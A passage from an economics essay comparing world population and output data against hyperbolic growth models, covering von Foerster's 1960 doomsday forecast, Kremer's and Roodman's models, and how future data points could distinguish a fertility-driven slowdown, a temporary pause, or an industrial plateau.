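Population growth is now about a fifth of what the line gives. It has fallen steadily while population more than doubled, whereas output growth only stopped rising.

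Since 1980 the points have followed a nearly straight downward line, on which the growth rate would reach zero at about 12 billion people. The UN expects the population to peak below that, at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. Logistic growth also produces a straight falling line when a population runs out of room, so the plot alone doesn't show whether growth is slowing because of crowding or because people are choosing to have fewer children.

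If growth had slowed because people were running short of resources, income should have fallen and death rates should have risen. Instead, world income per person rose more than fourfold between 1950 and 2019, and the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. This is the demographic transition, in which people have fewer children as they become richer and better educated. Kremer's fuller model includes it, and he argued in 1993 that growth had dropped below his line because of rising income rather than war, disease or tyranny. Growth had fallen only slightly by then, so the much larger fall since is a success for that part of his model.

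### The outcome of the 1960 forecast

In 1960, *Doomsday*, by von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, forecast that human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. It did not keep growing that way. The paper's formula gave 131 billion people for the middle of 2025, but about 8.3 billion were alive on the forecast date.

Population stayed slightly above the formula's prediction until about 1993. *End of the world in 2026?*, which plots newer data beside the 1960 curve, puts the departure around the year 2000. A growth-level plot shows the change about twenty years earlier. At the population of 1970, the formula implies growth of about 2.0% a year, and actual growth over the next decade was 1.8%. By the 1980s the gap was more than half a percentage point. Population stayed close to the curve for so long because it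 had got ahead in the 1950s and 1960s, and it took decades of slower growth to fall back to the curve.

Newer data don't change the singularity date much if one fits only the hyperbolic period. Yakovenko (2025), in *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, finds hyperbolic growth from about 1700 and extrapolates it to a singularity in 2030. That curve implies population growth of about 14% a year in 2023, when actual growth was below 1%.

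Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, points out that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to act as a "people-stat", keeping population within bounds as a thermostat does temperature. Falling birth rates have had that effect, though nobody set a target. The failed doomsday date shows that a relation can closely fit two thousand years of data and still fail when families change how they behave, but it doesn't show that the relation was wrong before 1960.

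### Where the next points should fall

The latest output point is also far below its curve. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast world growth of 3.2% for 2025 and 3.1% for 2026. If output has grown by about 3% a year since 2019, it is now near $90 trillion in the 1990 dollars Roodman uses. His curve gives growth of about 8% at that level.

One explanation for the levelling off is that fertility fell, so richer societies no longer turn extra output into more people and therefore more potential inventors. This explains the population plot well but the output plot only partly. Population has kept rising, and in Kremer's simple model technology improves faster when population is larger. Income growth should therefore have sped up after 1960, but by the 1980s it had fallen by more than half.

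The explanation works better if each invention makes the next one harder to find, which is the case where Kremer's φ is below 1. Technology then needs a growing population to keep improving at a steady rate. With the values he matched to modern growth, technology in the long run grows twice as fast as population, and output about 2.7 times as fast. Population growth of 0.8% would support output growth of about 2%, and if population stayed constant, growth would eventually stop. Many economists expect a less drastic slowdown. Roodman describes the conventional view as growth settling at 2.5% a year or less during this century.

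Roodman leaves open the possibility that the slowdown is only a "century-scale pause", and points out that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. If it is a pause, future points should climb back toward the curve. To get there, output would have to produce inventors by some means other than more births, and his main candidate is AI. The length of the pause weakens this reading, because output has doubled more than three times since 1960 and the curve predicts faster growth at every doubling. Christiano still thought renewed acceleration was the best single guess, but accepted that decades of stagnation should raise the odds of more stagnation.

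On the regime reading, the recent points form an industrial plateau. Output growth has stayed between 3.0% and 3.8% in every decade since 1970, while output rose more than fivefold. No other account fits these decades so simply. But the components of that growth have changed. Population growth fell by 0.6 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2010s, while income growth rose by about one point, largely because poorer countries were catching up. Once they have caught up, the plateau can last only if the leading economies grow faster or population growth recovers.

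The table shows where each reading would put the point when output has doubled again, to about $180 trillion.

| Reading | Output growth at $180 trillion | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Falling fertility broke the loop | Below 2% and falling | Decades of growth at 3% or more with a stable population |
| Temporary pause | About 12% if growth is back on Roodman's curve | Another doubling at 3% or less |
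| Industrial plateau | 3% to 4% | A lasting fall below 2%, or a gradual climb above 5% |

At 3% a year that doubling takes about 23 years, so the plateau and the fertility explanation will be hard to tell apart for some time. A return to the curve could show up sooner. Christiano gave the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every year or two. By the time it made up a tenth of world output, it would add about five percentage points to world growth, and a year or two later about ten. The points on the plot would rise almost vertically. At first, it would be impossible to tell from them whether growth was returning to the old curve or entering a new regime.
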